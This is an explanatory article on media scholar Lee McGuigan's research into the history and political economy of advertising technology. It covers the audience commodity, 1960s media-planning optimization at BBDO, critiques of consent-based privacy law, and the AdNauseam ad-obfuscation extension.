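# Lee McGuigan: career and research on advertising technology

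## Who is Lee McGuigan, and what does he study?

Lee McGuigan is a media scholar at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). He studies the history and political economy of advertising, including how advertisers' money shapes the media and who benefits. Most of his work deals with advertising technology, or adtech, the systems used to decide which ads run and who sees them, and to measure their effects. In *Selling the American People*, an interview with Reissman for McGuigan's old graduate school, he explained that adtech ranges from click trackers to AI models that predict which picture will get a person to buy.

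In nearly everything he has written, McGuigan examines how advertisers came to treat attention and persuasion as things to calculate. The industry calls this ambition optimization, which means using data and a mathematical model to choose the advertising plan that scores highest on a chosen measure, such as sales per dollar spent. In his book *Selling the American People* (2023), he traces that ambition back to the 1950s.

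### Career

McGuigan earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the University of Western Ontario, finishing the master's in media studies in 2011 under Edward Comor. He completed his PhD in 2018 at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. Joseph Turow, who has written widely on marketers' use of personal data, supervised the dissertation, and Oscar Gandy, Carolyn Marvin and Victor Pickard sat on the committee.

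McGuigan's 2018 dissertation, *Selling the American people*, gave the later book its title. The phrase comes from a television station executive who told the trade magazine *Broadcasting* in 1957 that no advertiser "interested in selling the American people" could ignore a medium that filled six or seven hours of their day. McGuigan liked the odd syntax because it can mean both that television sells products to the American people and that it sells them to advertisers.

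After Pennsylvania, he held a postdoctoral fellowship at Cornell Tech in New York with the Digital Life Initiative, a research group on ethics and digital technology. The group's newsletter, *DLI Dispatch* (2020), listed him among its returning fellows in September 2020. By May 2023 he was an assistant professor at UNC, where the UNC Hussman School of Journalism and Media's *Research Roundup* (2023) credited him with four new publications. The school's faculty page, *Lee McGuigan*, still gave that rank in May 2026. He is also a faculty research fellow at the university's Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life, according to his author page at the policy journal Internet Policy Review, *Lee McGuigan*.

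### The audience commodity

McGuigan started from a theory that predates adtech. It came from Dallas Smythe, a Canadian economist who was the first chief economist of the US Federal Communications Commission before he turned to media theory. In *Communications*, Smythe (1977) complained that Marxists had studied the messages in the mass media but ignored the business. He began by asking what advertisers get for their money.

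Smythe reasoned that advertisers, who don't spend money out of charity, must be buying the attention of audiences of a known type, in predictable numbers, at particular times. They can specify age, sex, income, town or country, or an interest in model trains. Ratings companies such as A.C. Nielsen check that they get the audiences they paid for. The product of ad-supported media is therefore the audience, which explains the name "audience commodity". The programmes attract people, keep their attention and put them in a mood to buy. Smythe called them the "free lunch", after the food that saloons once put out to draw in drinkers.

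He then argued, more contentiously, that audiences work for advertisers by learning which brands to want and spending their wages accordingly. He added that audiences even cover most of the costs. He estimated that in 1975 Canadian audiences directly paid about three times as much to be audiences as broadcasters and cable operators spent combined.

The main objection came from the British sociologist Graham Murdock, who thought Smythe focused so much on advertising that he underrated what the media communicate. Cinema, popular music, comics and popular fiction took little advertising money, yet they too taught people to accept the social order. Livant (1979) replied in *The Audience Commodity* that Murdock had collected exceptions without addressing the central claim. A network literally sells an audience to a buyer at a price, whereas a film "sells the system" only figuratively. That distinction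 is sound, but Livant's further claim that every medium makes and trades audiences all the time is harder to accept, since a cinema funded by ticket sales is selling films to viewers. Murdock's point limits how widely the theory applies, but does little to weaken it for the advertising-funded media McGuigan studies.

In 2014, McGuigan and Vincent Manzerolle published *The Audience Commodity in a Digital Age*, a collection that reprints Smythe's essay and Murdock's reply. McGuigan wrote the introduction. The collection also reprints Eileen Meehan's "third answer", in which she argued that the commodity being sold is the rating, a measurement firm's product, rather than the audience itself. New chapters apply the theory to search engines, social media and mobile phones. Comor, McGuigan's former supervisor, contributed one subtitled "A Plea for Precision".

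In an interview with Svec (2015), *On Dallas Smythe's "Audience Commodity"*, the editors dismissed much of the argument over terminology as policing orthodoxy and said that Smythe's ideas were useful as heuristics for seeing how commercial media operate. They thought he had exaggerated his originality, but that his theory fit the internet better than the broadcasting he knew. Whether or not scrolling counts as labour, people who use digital media produce data that companies process into something they can sell. This looser reading means McGuigan does not have to defend the claim that watching television is a job. It also makes the theory difficult to refute, so his later work relies mainly on historical evidence.

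### From television to direct marketing

McGuigan first applied the theory to shopping by remote control. His master's thesis, *Commodity Audience, Commodity Everything* (2011), examined "t-commerce", systems that let cable viewers buy a product in an advertisement, or the clothes on a character, with a few clicks. McGuigan disagreed with enthusiasts who called it a revolution. He argued that commercial television had always made its money by assembling audiences whose capacity to buy made them valuable to advertisers. T-commerce made it quicker to buy an advertised product and recorded what each household did. The industry also wanted it for defensive reasons, because viewers with digital recorders were skipping the commercials and advertisers were asking for proof that their money produced sales.

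*Direct Marketing and the Productive Capacity of Commercial Television*, an early article in *Television & New Media*, traced the same change through Canoe Ventures, a joint venture of large US cable companies. McGuigan argued that television was adopting the standards of direct marketing, the business of mail-order catalogues and coupons. Direct marketers judge an ad by the responses it brings in, whereas television had traditionally charged for the number of people who might have seen it.

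McGuigan's (2017) *The Productive Capacity of Commercial Television* offered an explanation for why shopping from the living room did not arrive on schedule. The essay won the International Association for Media and Communication Research's award in memory of Smythe. Economists use "productive capacity" to mean what a plant can turn out, and McGuigan used the term to ask what a media system, as built, can and cannot easily produce. He separated the system's technical infrastructure, the hardware and software, from its administrative infrastructure, the habits and routines of the people who run the business.

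Cable operators had the technology to send different ads to different homes. But Comcast had grown by buying rivals, and its national network was made up of incompatible systems, so a national campaign had to be set up separately on each one. Operators did not want to scrap working equipment before they had paid it off. Agencies bought television by volume and reach, and a campaign tailored to a small share of one company's subscribers made no sense by those measures.

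The case is good evidence against the idea that technology drives media change by itself, but it is weaker evidence about viewers. McGuigan wrote at length about how the industry hoped to turn people into constant consumers, and he conceded that nobody could be certain how they would respond.

### How an online ad reaches a page

Much of what cable companies struggled to build was easier to build on the web, because sending a page to a browser already creates a record of who asked for what. Suppose a woman looks at walking boots in an online shop on Monday, and on Tuesday opens an article on a newspaper's site. The article loads with an empty ad slot, and code on the page sends a request to an ad exchange, a marketplace where publishers offer such slots one at a time as readers arrive. The request typically includes the article's address, the size of the slot, the type of device, a rough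 location and an identifier for the browser.

That identifier often comes from a third-party cookie, a small file placed in her browser by a company other than the site she is visiting. If the same adtech company has code on both the shop's site and the newspaper's, it can read its cookie in both places and connect the two visits. Some browsers block third-party cookies. The newspaper may also hold first-party data, which a company collects in its own dealings with a person, such as the email address she logs in with or her subscription record. If she gave the shop the same email address, the two companies can match their records without a cookie.

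The exchange passes the request to demand-side platforms, the software that buys slots for advertisers. Each platform looks up any profile it has for the identifier and calculates a bid. If it estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the ad will produce a sale, and a sale is worth $40 to the shop, the slot is worth at most 0.4 cents, or $4 per thousand showings. The highest bidder wins, usually within a fraction of a second. The trade calls this process real-time bidding, and Choi, Mela and colleagues (2017) review the research on it in *Online Display Advertising Markets*. *Efficient Large-Scale Internet Media Selection Optimization for Online Display Advertising* reports that most of the platforms' algorithms are strictly proprietary, and that many value each showing separately, ignoring the overlap between different sites' readers.

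The boot ad now appears, and code reports that it loaded and whether she clicked. If she buys the boots on Friday, code on the shop's checkout page reports that too. The next step is attribution, working out which ad, if any, led to the purchase. A common rule credits the last ad she clicked.

But she was already looking at boots on Monday. In Fast Company's *Adtech's surveillance ambitions are decades in the making*, McGuigan illustrated the difficulty with an old trade joke that the surest way to get coupons redeemed is to hand them to people as they walk into the store. If 50 of 10,000 people who see the ad buy, and 45 buy in a matching group of 10,000 who never saw it, the ad caused about five sales, but a simple attribution rule could credit it with all 50.

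McGuigan doubts that the industry will ever really solve this, because separating an ad's influence from everything else that affects a purchase is "virtually impossible". That is a little too strong, since an advertiser can estimate an ad's average effect by withholding it from a randomly chosen group. But purchases are so rare that the test needs a great many people, and it still cannot show which buyers the ad persuaded. McGuigan also observes that advertisers keep paying for more data and measurement because they worry that advertising may not work at all.

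On Google's or Meta's own services, a single company handles most of these steps. People in the business call such a platform a walled garden because it sells ads using data it keeps inside its own services. The platform recognises users by their logins, runs the auction and reports the results, so advertisers depend heavily on the seller's account of how well the ads performed.

This automated buying and selling is called programmatic advertising. In a later article, *Automating the Audience Commodity*, McGuigan used archives to trace it to spot television, the trade in advertising time on individual local stations, challenging the view in most accounts that it began with the internet. Buying spot time involved a lot of information and many small transactions, and from the 1950s the business used computers to speed up the work and search for the mathematically best schedule. In his view,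 automation grew gradually out of that effort to coordinate deals.

### Collaborators

McGuigan often writes with others. Besides the 2014 collection with Manzerolle, he published a 2015 article with Murdock, who had earlier criticised Smythe. He later cited that article on how advertising speeds goods from producer to buyer. He and Marcel Rosa-Salas wrote a 2023 chapter on how marketers construct "Hispanic consumers" as a category. They argued that marketers build the category from both mathematical models of buying behaviour and racial ideas about how a good consumer acts, and they linked today's discriminatory targeting to mid-twentieth-century management science.

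Several of McGuigan's other collaborators have ties to Cornell Tech. Helen Nissenbaum, who directed its Digital Life Initiative, has worked with him on consent and resistance to tracking. Jake Goldenfein, a former fellow at the initiative, co-wrote a 2023 article with him on the law behind platform advertising. McGuigan has also studied the advertising industry's privacy reforms with Ido Sivan-Sevilla, who was a fellow at the same time as him; Yan Shvartzshnaider, a visiting researcher at the initiative in 2020; Patrick Parham; and Sarah Myers West.

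## Where does he say advertising technology came from?

In *Selling the American People* (MIT Press, 2023, free online), McGuigan traces adtech to the 1950s and 1960s, when advertising agencies bought computers and hired mathematicians to help them decide where to run ads. He argues that by the time the web arrived, marketers had spent about forty years imagining uses for data on everybody's behaviour, but had mostly failed to put them into practice.

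The mathematics came from operations research, a set of methods that military planners used in the Second World War to get the most from limited ships, planes and supplies. After the war, the methods moved into business, along with many of the people who knew them, and became part of a new field called management science. In this field, a manager describes a complicated decision as a mathematical model and uses an algorithm to look for the best answer. McGuigan told Fast Company that these experts "wanted to flex their muscles" in the corporate world and made impressive-seeming claims about how efficient they could make businesses.

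McGuigan uses the double meaning of the book's title to explain why the search went on so long. Advertisers sell goods and media companies sell audiences, and both expect to earn more if somebody can predict who will buy what. In his interview with Reissman, he called these "twin processes" the key forces behind forms of adtech that only seem new.

### The agencies' problem

McGuigan wrote about agencies' media departments, which buy advertising space and time, while historians of advertising have mostly written about the people who make the ads. The broadcasting historian Cynthia Meyers thinks this fills a large gap in the history of the business. In her review of the book, Meyers (2024) explains that agencies traditionally made their money from commissions. If a client bought $100 of newspaper space, the agency passed $85 to the newspaper and kept $15. An agency therefore earned more when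 its client spent more, and clients suspected that agencies gave advice that served their own interests. From about 1915, agencies built up research departments and used the numbers they produced to defend themselves.

Television made ad buying harder. In its early years, a single advertiser often sponsored a whole programme, as General Electric did with *General Electric Theater*. During the 1950s and 1960s, the networks moved to selling time in one-minute units, so several advertisers shared a programme that none of them controlled. Media departments now had to choose among many minutes with different prices and audiences, and agencies began hiring what the trade called "math men".

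The trade magazine Sponsor (1962) reported that one New York agency, BBDO, had spent about $47 million on spot radio and television the year before. At the usual 15 per cent commission, the agency would have earned around $7 million on that spending.

### Linear programming at BBDO

The agency BBDO did the most to publicise the new methods. In 1961 it began drawing up media schedules with linear programming, a technique the mathematician George Dantzig had worked out for the US Air Force in the late 1940s. Linear programming finds the highest total possible with limited resources, when each item adds a fixed amount to the total and uses up a fixed amount of some resource. For BBDO the items were ads and the main resource was the client's money.

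Herbert Maneloveg, who ran BBDO's media department of 140 people, described the model's inputs to the trade. The client and the agency first worked out where a product's buyers lived, what sort of people they were, and whether they bought a lot or a little. Then they would "place a weighted value on these people". The model also needed data on who was watching television. BBDO's staff liked a new survey of audiences around Salt Lake City, which broke down viewers by age and sex, homes by income and family size, and housewives by education. The model produced a schedule meant to reach the most likely customers, whereas older methods had aimed to reach the most homes.

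Maneloveg promoted this as "zeroing in" on a product's prospects and contrasted it with agencies that bought on ratings alone. His colleague Mike Donovan was less enthusiastic, doubting that computers would make it any easier to buy spots, though he thought they should make it faster. The staff also had to reassure their own profession, telling Sponsor that the computer would "abet — not abolish" the media man.

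### How such a model chooses

This invented example has the same parts. An agency has $100,000 to spend. A magazine page costs $20,000 and reaches 4 million readers. A television spot costs $30,000 and reaches 6 million viewers, and only two spots are for sale. The planners weight each magazine reader at 0.5 and each television viewer at 0.6 for this client, perhaps because more of the viewers already buy the product. A page scores 2.0 million weighted exposures and a spot scores 3.6 million.

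If *m* is the number of pages and *t* the number of spots, the computer has to make 2.0*m* + 3.6*t* as large as possible while keeping the cost in thousands of dollars, 20*m* + 30*t*, at or below 100 and *t* at or below 2. Television adds 1.2 million points for every $10,000 and the magazine adds 1.0 million, so the best plan is to buy both spots and spend the remaining $40,000 on two pages, for a score of 11.2 million.

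Suppose someone at the client argues that the magazine's readers have more money, and the planners raise those readers' weight from 0.5 to 0.75. A page now scores 3 million, or 1.5 million per $10,000. The best plan becomes five pages and no television, with a score of 15 million.

| Plan | Cost | Score at first weights | Score with magazine readers up by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages, no spots | $100,000 | 10.0 million | **15.0 million** |
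| 3 pages, 1 spot | $90,000 | 9.6 million | 12.6 million |
| 2 pages, 2 spots | $100,000 | **11.2 million** | 13.2 million |

The plan flipped because somebody changed their mind about whose attention counts, and any increase above 20 per cent would have flipped it. Prices and the magazine's readership stayed the same, and the arithmetic is right both times. A client can see this happening with two options, but with hundreds of stations and magazines, the client sees only a schedule and a score.

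Another weakness of the model is that it gives the fifth page the same value as the first, even though many of the same people will see all five.

### What the planners did not know

John Tyson, a BBDO vice president in Chicago, more or less admitted the difficulty while promoting the method in a talk to the city's Broadcast Advertising Club, covered by the trade magazine *Broadcasting Telecasting* (1963). He said agencies had been playing "Russian roulette" with their guesses about audiences, and that linear programming would force them to find out what a daytime commercial was worth compared with an evening one, or print compared with television. Many people had strong opinions about this, he said, "but you find nobody who knows". BBDO was nevertheless already running and promoting a model that relied on these values. They weight ads rather than people, but they enter the score in the same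 way.

Tyson also predicted that broadcasters would have to supply more uniform data to suit the computers and would design programmes around the people a particular company wanted to reach. McGuigan similarly told Reissman that the logic of ad-supported media as a whole is to produce content that will gather profitable groups of people.

Agencies without their own mathematicians could buy a service. The same issue of the magazine described Media-Mix, from a company called Simulmatics, which estimated how many people a proposed campaign would reach and how often. Simulmatics charged up to $7,000 to assess one year's schedule and $1,000 each for a second and a third, though it was cutting its prices to attract smaller agencies. Its computer files covered radio, about 270 television stations, about 36 magazines, and newspapers. For radio, it had ratings from 58 of the 98 counties in its sample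 and estimated the other 40 from those. McGuigan has criticized advertising measurement today for a similar mix of direct observation and "speculative prospecting".

### Addressable and shoppable television

The second half of the book follows four abilities that today's adtech companies advertise as their own: automated buying, messages for individuals, instant purchase, and proof that an ad produced a sale. McGuigan finds earlier versions of each. Direct mail, for instance, was the only medium that could firmly connect a sale to an ad for most of the twentieth century, because the advertiser could print a code on the order form.

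His history of the attempt to reach individual households is the most convincing of these. BBDO's data had described groups of people. From the 1980s, large cable companies installed "addressable" systems, which connected the box on each customer's television to a central computer that held the subscriber records. They built these systems to switch a customer's channels on or off without sending a truck, but some people in the business quickly saw that the same systems could send different commercials to different houses.

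In the 1980s and into the 1990s they could not do it on any scale, because the cable systems lacked the bandwidth. Still, they had a database of identified households and a plan to sell advertising with it before most people had heard of the web. McGuigan thinks this way of talking about audiences carried over into the design of internet advertising. That is plausible, but the resemblance doesn't show that the later group got the idea from the earlier one. He also told Fast Company that today's adtech companies mostly seem unaware of their predecessors. If so, the more likely explanation for the resemblance is that both groups worked for advertisers who wanted the same thing.

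Shopping through the television has disappointed for even longer. In 1944 the department store Macy's put on a "teleshopping" programme, when very few Americans owned a set. In the 1990s the television industry was working on ways for viewers to buy the clothes that characters wore. Marketers called this the "Jennifer Aniston sweater", after the star of *Friends*. Miller (2008), in *Jennifer Aniston*, reported for a trade site 64 years after the Macy's programme that everyone had agreed it was a fabulous idea but the technology hadn't materialised.

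These episodes show a lasting wish for people to buy things while watching television, but they are weaker evidence of a single line of development. Macy's and the cable companies had little else in common, and a historian could probably find somebody with the same wish in any decade since television began. The BBDO and cable cases are stronger evidence because they involve particular machines, records and methods that have recognisable counterparts in today's adtech.

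### Did optimization work?

The computers probably did help with office work. Agencies had a great deal of paperwork, and even Donovan expected to get through it faster. But there is little evidence about whether the plans the computers produced sold more products.

The best-documented results from the period come from Little and Lodish, two management scientists at MIT. Their 1969 paper, *A Media Planning Calculus*, described MEDIAC, a system that let a planner type judgements and data into a remote terminal and get back an improved schedule. They reported improvements of 5 to more than 20 per cent over previous schedules, with computing costs of less than one per cent of the media cost. But the model calculated those improvements from the user's own inputs, and nobody had checked them against sales.

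Such a figure can mean little, as the invented example shows. With the first set of weights, an agency that switched from five pages to two pages and two spots could report a 12 per cent improvement. With the second set, an agency that made the opposite switch could report an improvement of almost 14 per cent, and both reports would be accurate under the model.

The book has much stronger evidence for another claim, that talk of optimization gave authority to the people who offered it. That authority was useful to agencies because their clients distrusted the commission system. Meyers notes that BBDO's optimized schedules could also persuade clients to buy more airtime. McGuigan told Reissman that advertisers and agencies have long used data both to make decisions and "to tell authoritative stories about those decisions", and he sees the same themes in how companies now promote AI.

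People inside the field judged its success similarly. *The Rise of Management Science in Advertising*, a 1960s article in the journal *Management Science*, recounts how the field grew in a decade from modest experiments to "full scale systems". The signs of growth it lists are the size of the problems researchers tackled and the range of techniques they used, neither of which measures whether the advertising worked.

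Hessler (2024), in *Lee McGuigan, Selling the American People*, writes that one of the book's most valuable features is its attention to optimization as an idea. On her reading, the dream of optimization existed before any machine could achieve it, and persisted even when machines fell short. McGuigan similarly told Fast Company that much of the book is "really about failures and persistence in the face of repeated failures".

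Using computers did not automatically bring authority. In another 1962 issue, Sponsor quoted Tillson, a media executive at the Chicago agency Leo Burnett, who thought that "timebuying can be done better and faster by people". Hessler notes that McGuigan covers these quarrels, in which managers, accountants, salesmen, creative staff and clients each saw something to gain or lose from the computer. What agencies told their clients is easier to document than what the clients believed. Some clients may have been impressed by the mathematics, while others may only have wanted punctual billing.

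### How much did the web change?

McGuigan starts the story in the 1950s, but *Profit over Privacy*, another history of the subject, dates the construction of surveillance advertising to the 1990s, when marketers, start-ups, investors and politicians turned the web into a system for commercial monitoring. It also describes online surveillance advertising as an acceleration of older trends, so the two accounts are partly compatible.

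If a coalition built the adtech system in the 1990s, different laws in that decade might have prevented it. McGuigan puts the cause further back, in the decision to pay for media with advertising at all, so he doubts that small reforms to adtech will do much.

His evidence shows that the ambition and much of the mathematics are older than the web, but not that web tracking was bound to follow. BBDO's planners worked from general audience surveys and had no record of what a particular person did and later bought. Somebody had to build the means of collecting that information, and governments had to allow it. The early cable systems came closest, but they held records on the company's own subscribers, whereas a third-party cookie can follow a browser across unrelated sites.

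### What reviewers disputed

The book drew reviews in several fields, including Mellet's *Lee McGuigan, Selling the American People* (2024) in the French journal *Réseaux*. Meyers and Hessler both admired the research, but each had one main reservation.

Meyers objected that advertising's critics and its salesmen both assume that advertising has strong effects. Adtech companies have a strong incentive to claim that they can manipulate people, because that is what they are selling. She asked how much of this claim is puffery. She also pointed out that some of what audiences like, such as sex and violence, is older than mass advertising, so it isn't obvious whether advertisers shape audiences' tastes or follow them.

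This objection barely weakens the historical argument. McGuigan himself says that many of the industry's claims are overblown, and his history of people who kept promising what they couldn't deliver can be right even if the promises were false. The objection is more serious for his warnings about the present. He suggests that Google and Meta have gained the power to "configure choice architectures", meaning to arrange the options from which people choose, by applying machine learning to huge records of behaviour. If that is a claim about how far ads change what people do, evidence about the industry's ambitions can't establish it.

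McGuigan also makes an argument that depends less on ads being persuasive. He writes that "discrimination is the point" of data-driven marketing, because its purpose is to find differences between people and act on them. Hessler finds this a useful correction to critics who hope that fairer data would make the system just. A company that shows a good mortgage offer only in rich neighbourhoods has withheld something from everyone else, even if its ads are unpersuasive. But the argument needs a case like this, because a company that shows walking boots only to walkers is also discriminating, in the sense of telling people apart, and it is hard to say who has lost anything. The word "discrimination" covers both cases, but whether sorting people does harm depends on what is on offer and who misses out.

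He also argues that adtech moves money upwards whether or not the ads work. American companies can deduct advertising from their taxes, and the firms in the middle of each transaction collect fees. Meyers's doubts about persuasion don't weaken this argument. If anything, they make the transfer look worse, since advertisers would be getting very little for those fees.

Hessler was concerned that McGuigan left out the audience. Because he studied institutions, readers learn what executives hoped viewers would do but very little about what it was like to be a viewer. She noted that he drew on the media scholar Ien Ang, who argued in 1991 that television ratings give the industry a way to talk about audiences but don't describe real viewers. Hessler took Ang's argument to imply that someone should study those viewers.

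She is right about the gap, though it matters more in some chapters than in others. A history of how BBDO bought airtime doesn't need to cover viewers, but the story of the Aniston sweater does, because one obvious explanation for decades of failure is that most people watching *Friends* did not want to stop and buy a sweater. McGuigan relies mainly on the industry's own sources, which are good for showing why executives kept trying but much less useful for finding out whether viewers were interested.

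## Can people consent to advertising designed to steer them?

Companies that track people for advertising usually say that those people agreed to it. American privacy law largely accepts this defense. It relies on privacy self-management, which leaves people to protect their own privacy by accepting or refusing a company's terms. *Managed Sovereigns* (Goldenfein and McGuigan, 2023) argues that this approach can't protect anyone from a business built on predicting and influencing what they do, and that it mainly makes that business look legitimate.

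### The consumer and the user

Goldenfein and McGuigan argue that when a woman opens an online account, American regulators assume she is a rational consumer who knows what she wants and has weighed the service against the data she must give up. Under the system lawyers call "notice and choice", the company publishes a privacy policy, she accepts it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the company breaks it. Goldenfein and McGuigan trace this approach to privacy principles from the 1970s and to rational choice theory, in which people rank their preferences consistently and act on them. If that theory is right, her agreement is good evidence that the deal makes her better off.

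Once she has signed up, the company's ad system represents her differently, as a set of patterns and probabilities. Her "interests" are often guesses based on what she and people who resemble her have done. The system may have her age or sex wrong, and the company has no reason to fix this if the wrong label helps predict her clicks. Advertisers pay for these guesses because they believe they can make a purchase more likely by changing what she sees and when.

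Goldenfein and McGuigan call the first picture the "consumer" and the second the "user", and they think platforms need both. A company uses the consumer's agreement to collect data and to defend itself against stricter regulation, and it sells the user's predictability to advertisers.

Advertising people told both stories long before the internet. In 1971 a vice president of the agency J. Walter Thompson, speaking for the industry's trade bodies, assured the FTC that consumers "are not sheep". The same agency had employed John B. Watson, a founder of behaviourist psychology, for decades, and he spread the idea that experts could predict and manage what consumers do. The paper argues that the two stories are useful together, regardless of who believes them. It doesn't allege a conspiracy or claim that the industry has fooled regulators.

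### Why stronger privacy laws don't settle it

European data protection law gives people rights that continue after they sign up, including rights to see, correct and delete their data. These rights draw on a 1983 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court, ruling on a census, held that people may decide how to present themselves to others. Goldenfein and McGuigan reply that ad systems work by inference. Even if a man corrects his age in a company's records, the system can still group him with people who click as he does. If it does use the correction, he may only become easier to sell to advertisers.

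They say less about the right to object. Under EU rules, a person can tell a company to stop using their data for direct marketing, including any profiling for it, and the company must comply. This is a stronger power than correcting a record, but each person still has to find out who holds their data and ask them to stop.

Goldenfein and McGuigan's main legal evidence is a 2021 Australian case about location settings on Android phones. The obvious switch did not turn off all of Google's location tracking, and users had to find another setting in a separate list. The court heard from experts in behavioural economics about how people tend to use such menus, and found that the design would probably mislead reasonable users. Goldenfein and McGuigan call this a sensible development because the judge considered how people really make decisions. But the ruling improved only the moment of choosing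 and did not limit how Google could later influence people with the data it was still allowed to collect.

The case supports that point well. The technical evidence is thinner, because the two did not examine an ad system themselves and relied on other scholars, such as Kelley Cotter and colleagues, who studied how Facebook sorts people by interest.

### Can someone agree to be persuaded?

People often agree to be influenced. A man may hire a trainer to talk him into exercise he would otherwise skip, and his agreement is valid even though he knows he will be easily swayed by the end of the session. Being predictable doesn't make a person irrational either. A system that predicts a walker will buy boots may be right because she needs them. The two pictures are therefore less contradictory than the paper suggests.

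Goldenfein and McGuigan consider a version of this objection. A behavioural economist might say that people think carefully when they accept the terms and act on impulse later, so protecting the first decision is enough. They answer that no existing privacy policy explains how a company makes money from people's moments of poor judgement, and that no settings page lets people choose how strongly the company manages them. They cite no survey of policies to support this sweeping claim, but it fairly describes how policies are usually worded. Suppose an ad system learns that a man tends to bet again just after losing, and shows him betting ads at those times. He would not learn this from a policy that promised "more relevant ads", whereas the trainer's client knows what he is paying for and can tell the trainer to stop.

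A more honest policy and a better settings page would meet that complaint, so they add that even informed agreement would not show that people are better off, because the ad system influences the preferences people would use to judge. This argument is too broad, since it would also cast doubt on agreeing to the trainer or to psychotherapy, both of which are meant to change what a person wants.

The paper mentions only in passing that ad systems draw conclusions about one person from the behaviour of others, but this is a better reason to doubt consent. Each person who accepts tracking helps the company make guesses about people who agreed to share much less.

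### What if the ads barely work?

Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, argued in his book *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that advertisers overpay for online ads much as investors overpaid for bundles of bad mortgages. People ignore or block many of the ads, fraudsters fake some of the clicks, and the market is so opaque that buyers can't easily tell what they have bought. If he is right, some warnings about steering repeat the industry's sales talk, as Meyers suspected when she reviewed McGuigan's book.

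Goldenfein and McGuigan concede that prediction and influence "may not be as effective as proponents suggest". They note that many advertising professionals still plan campaigns partly with old categories such as age and lifestyle. They write that the business is enormously profitable anyway, because advertisers believe that more data gives them more influence.

Those profits are weak evidence of a company's power over any one person. In the earlier walking boots example, the ad caused about five extra sales among 10,000 people. Those sales are worth $200 to the shop, and the ads cost it at most $40. The shop and the ad companies both make money even though the ad made no difference to almost everyone. The ad companies also collected data on all 10,000 people.

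Much of the paper's conclusion would hold even if the ads had no effect. Companies would still collect data under agreements that don't explain how they use it, and consent rules would still make this look like a fair bargain. Weak ads would make the bargain harder to defend, since people would be giving up their privacy for something of little use even to advertisers.

But Goldenfein and McGuigan also conclude that regulators should recognise personalization and targeted advertising as harms in themselves that measures of consumer welfare or market efficiency can't capture. If the harm is that companies steer people, then the ads must work on at least some people some of the time. Otherwise the harm must be something else, such as the tracking itself, or that people in poorer neighbourhoods never see a good mortgage offer. Goldenfein and McGuigan don't choose between these accounts of the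 harm.

It doesn't propose a particular law either. It rejects replacing the rational consumer with a more realistic model of the mind, arguing that companies would find ways to profit from the new model too. The natural next step would be to ban some uses of data even when people have agreed to them, but a legislator who accepted the argument would still have to decide which uses to ban.

### Clicking on everything

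Nissenbaum has worked on a form of resistance that doesn't depend on legislators. She calls it obfuscation, adding false or misleading signals to data to make a person harder to profile. In 2014 she, Daniel Howe and Mushon Zer-Aviv released AdNauseam, a free browser extension that hides ads while clicking on them in the background. McGuigan wrote about it for MIT Technology Review in January 2021. In a passage quoted in InsideHook's *How to Confuse Google’s Ad Network and Reclaim Some Data Privacy*, he compared it to jamming radar with false signals.

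According to Howe and Nissenbaum's *Engineering Privacy and Protest*, the extension clicks on an ad by sending the request a browser would send if a person clicked. To protect the user from malicious software, it doesn't run any code that comes back, and it blocks incoming cookies. Some ad companies count a click only after their code has run, so they don't count the extension's clicks. Users can also set how likely the extension is to click on each ad, from 0 to 100 per cent. A low setting should make the false clicks harder to spot. Clicking on every ad makes a stronger protest, but an ad company may notice the pattern and discard all of that person's clicks.

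McGuigan's article reported a test of whether Google would accept such clicks as real. The test used accounts set up for the purpose on Google Ads, where advertisers buy ads, and on AdSense, where website owners sell space for them. Browsers running AdNauseam visited a test website and clicked Google's ads there. People operated some of the browsers, and a program called Selenium operated four others. Google charged for clicks from the human-run browsers and from three of the four automated ones, and the AdSense account earned $100.

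Later accounts disagree about who ran the test. Some credit the magazine, but InsideHook credits Nissenbaum and McGuigan. InsideHook's version is more likely, since McGuigan wrote the article and the two were already collaborators. It would mean that one of the tool's makers helped to test it, so it would be useful for outsiders to repeat the test, although the main result came from Google's own billing.

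A Google spokeswoman, Leslie Pitterson, replied in a statement reprinted by the technology site Input that the company filters out "the vast majority" of this kind of activity and that a small experiment isn't representative. Her claim and the test result could both be true, because Google could catch most fake clicks and still miss AdNauseam's. The test used only a handful of browsers, which is too few to show how often Google misses them.

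The test also doesn't measure whether false clicks change the resulting profile, which is the question that matters most for privacy. Howe and Nissenbaum had written that a proper evaluation would need evidence of this change, as well as evidence that the clicks register. The billing results supply evidence only that the clicks register. Google could charge for a click but give it little weight in guessing what a person likes, relying instead on searches or location. A researcher could test this by giving two sets of browsers the same browsing history, running AdNauseam on one set, and comparing the ads each set later receives. Without such a result, AdNauseam's makers have no good basis for the claim on their website that tracking and targeting "become futile".

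Howe and Nissenbaum point out that, with AdNauseam's default settings, the user sees ads only on sites that have promised not to track. She may therefore have no real clicks to disguise. The extension protects her much as an ad blocker would, and its false clicks mainly serve to spoil the data that companies pool about everybody. Spoiling that data would take far more users than AdNauseam has.

### Is it click fraud?

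Many advertisers pay by the click, so a false click that gets past Google's filters costs them money. Sean Blanchfield, who ran PageFair, a firm that advised publishers on ad blockers, objected that advertisers couldn't tell AdNauseam from deliberate click fraud. He thought it would destroy the businesses behind its users' favourite websites if it became popular.

Howe and Nissenbaum answer that people commit click fraud for money. The typical offender is a website owner who uses robots or low-paid workers to click the ads on their own site, whereas AdNauseam's users earn nothing. Howe and Nissenbaum add that a program acting on someone's instructions is that person's proxy, and that nobody has a duty to click only on what interests them. They also say their target is tracking, and that ads matched to the content of a page could still pay for free websites.

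This is a reasonable account of what fraud is, but it doesn't help the advertiser much. If a small shop pays $1 a click and has $20 a day to spend, 20 false clicks use up its budget before a customer has seen anything. Google also keeps a share of what advertisers pay, so it earns money from a protest against its own tracking unless it filters out the clicks. The makers hope that advertisers will lose trust in the system and push for change, which again depends on many more people joining in.

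Google removed AdNauseam from its Chrome store in January 2017. It told the makers that an extension must have a single clear purpose, and later that one extension should not both block and hide ads. It did not cite AdNauseam's clicking on ads as a reason. Howe and Nissenbaum found Google's explanation hard to believe, because most ad blockers both block and hide ads and Google had not banned them.

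### Does it still work in 2026?

The extension is still available for Firefox. In August 2026, Howe's *AdNauseam* page in Mozilla's extension store listed about 70,000 users and an update from 20 July. In late 2025, one reviewer complained in Mozilla's *Recensiones de AdNauseam* that the extension didn't seem to be clicking on anything, but its makers have updated it since.

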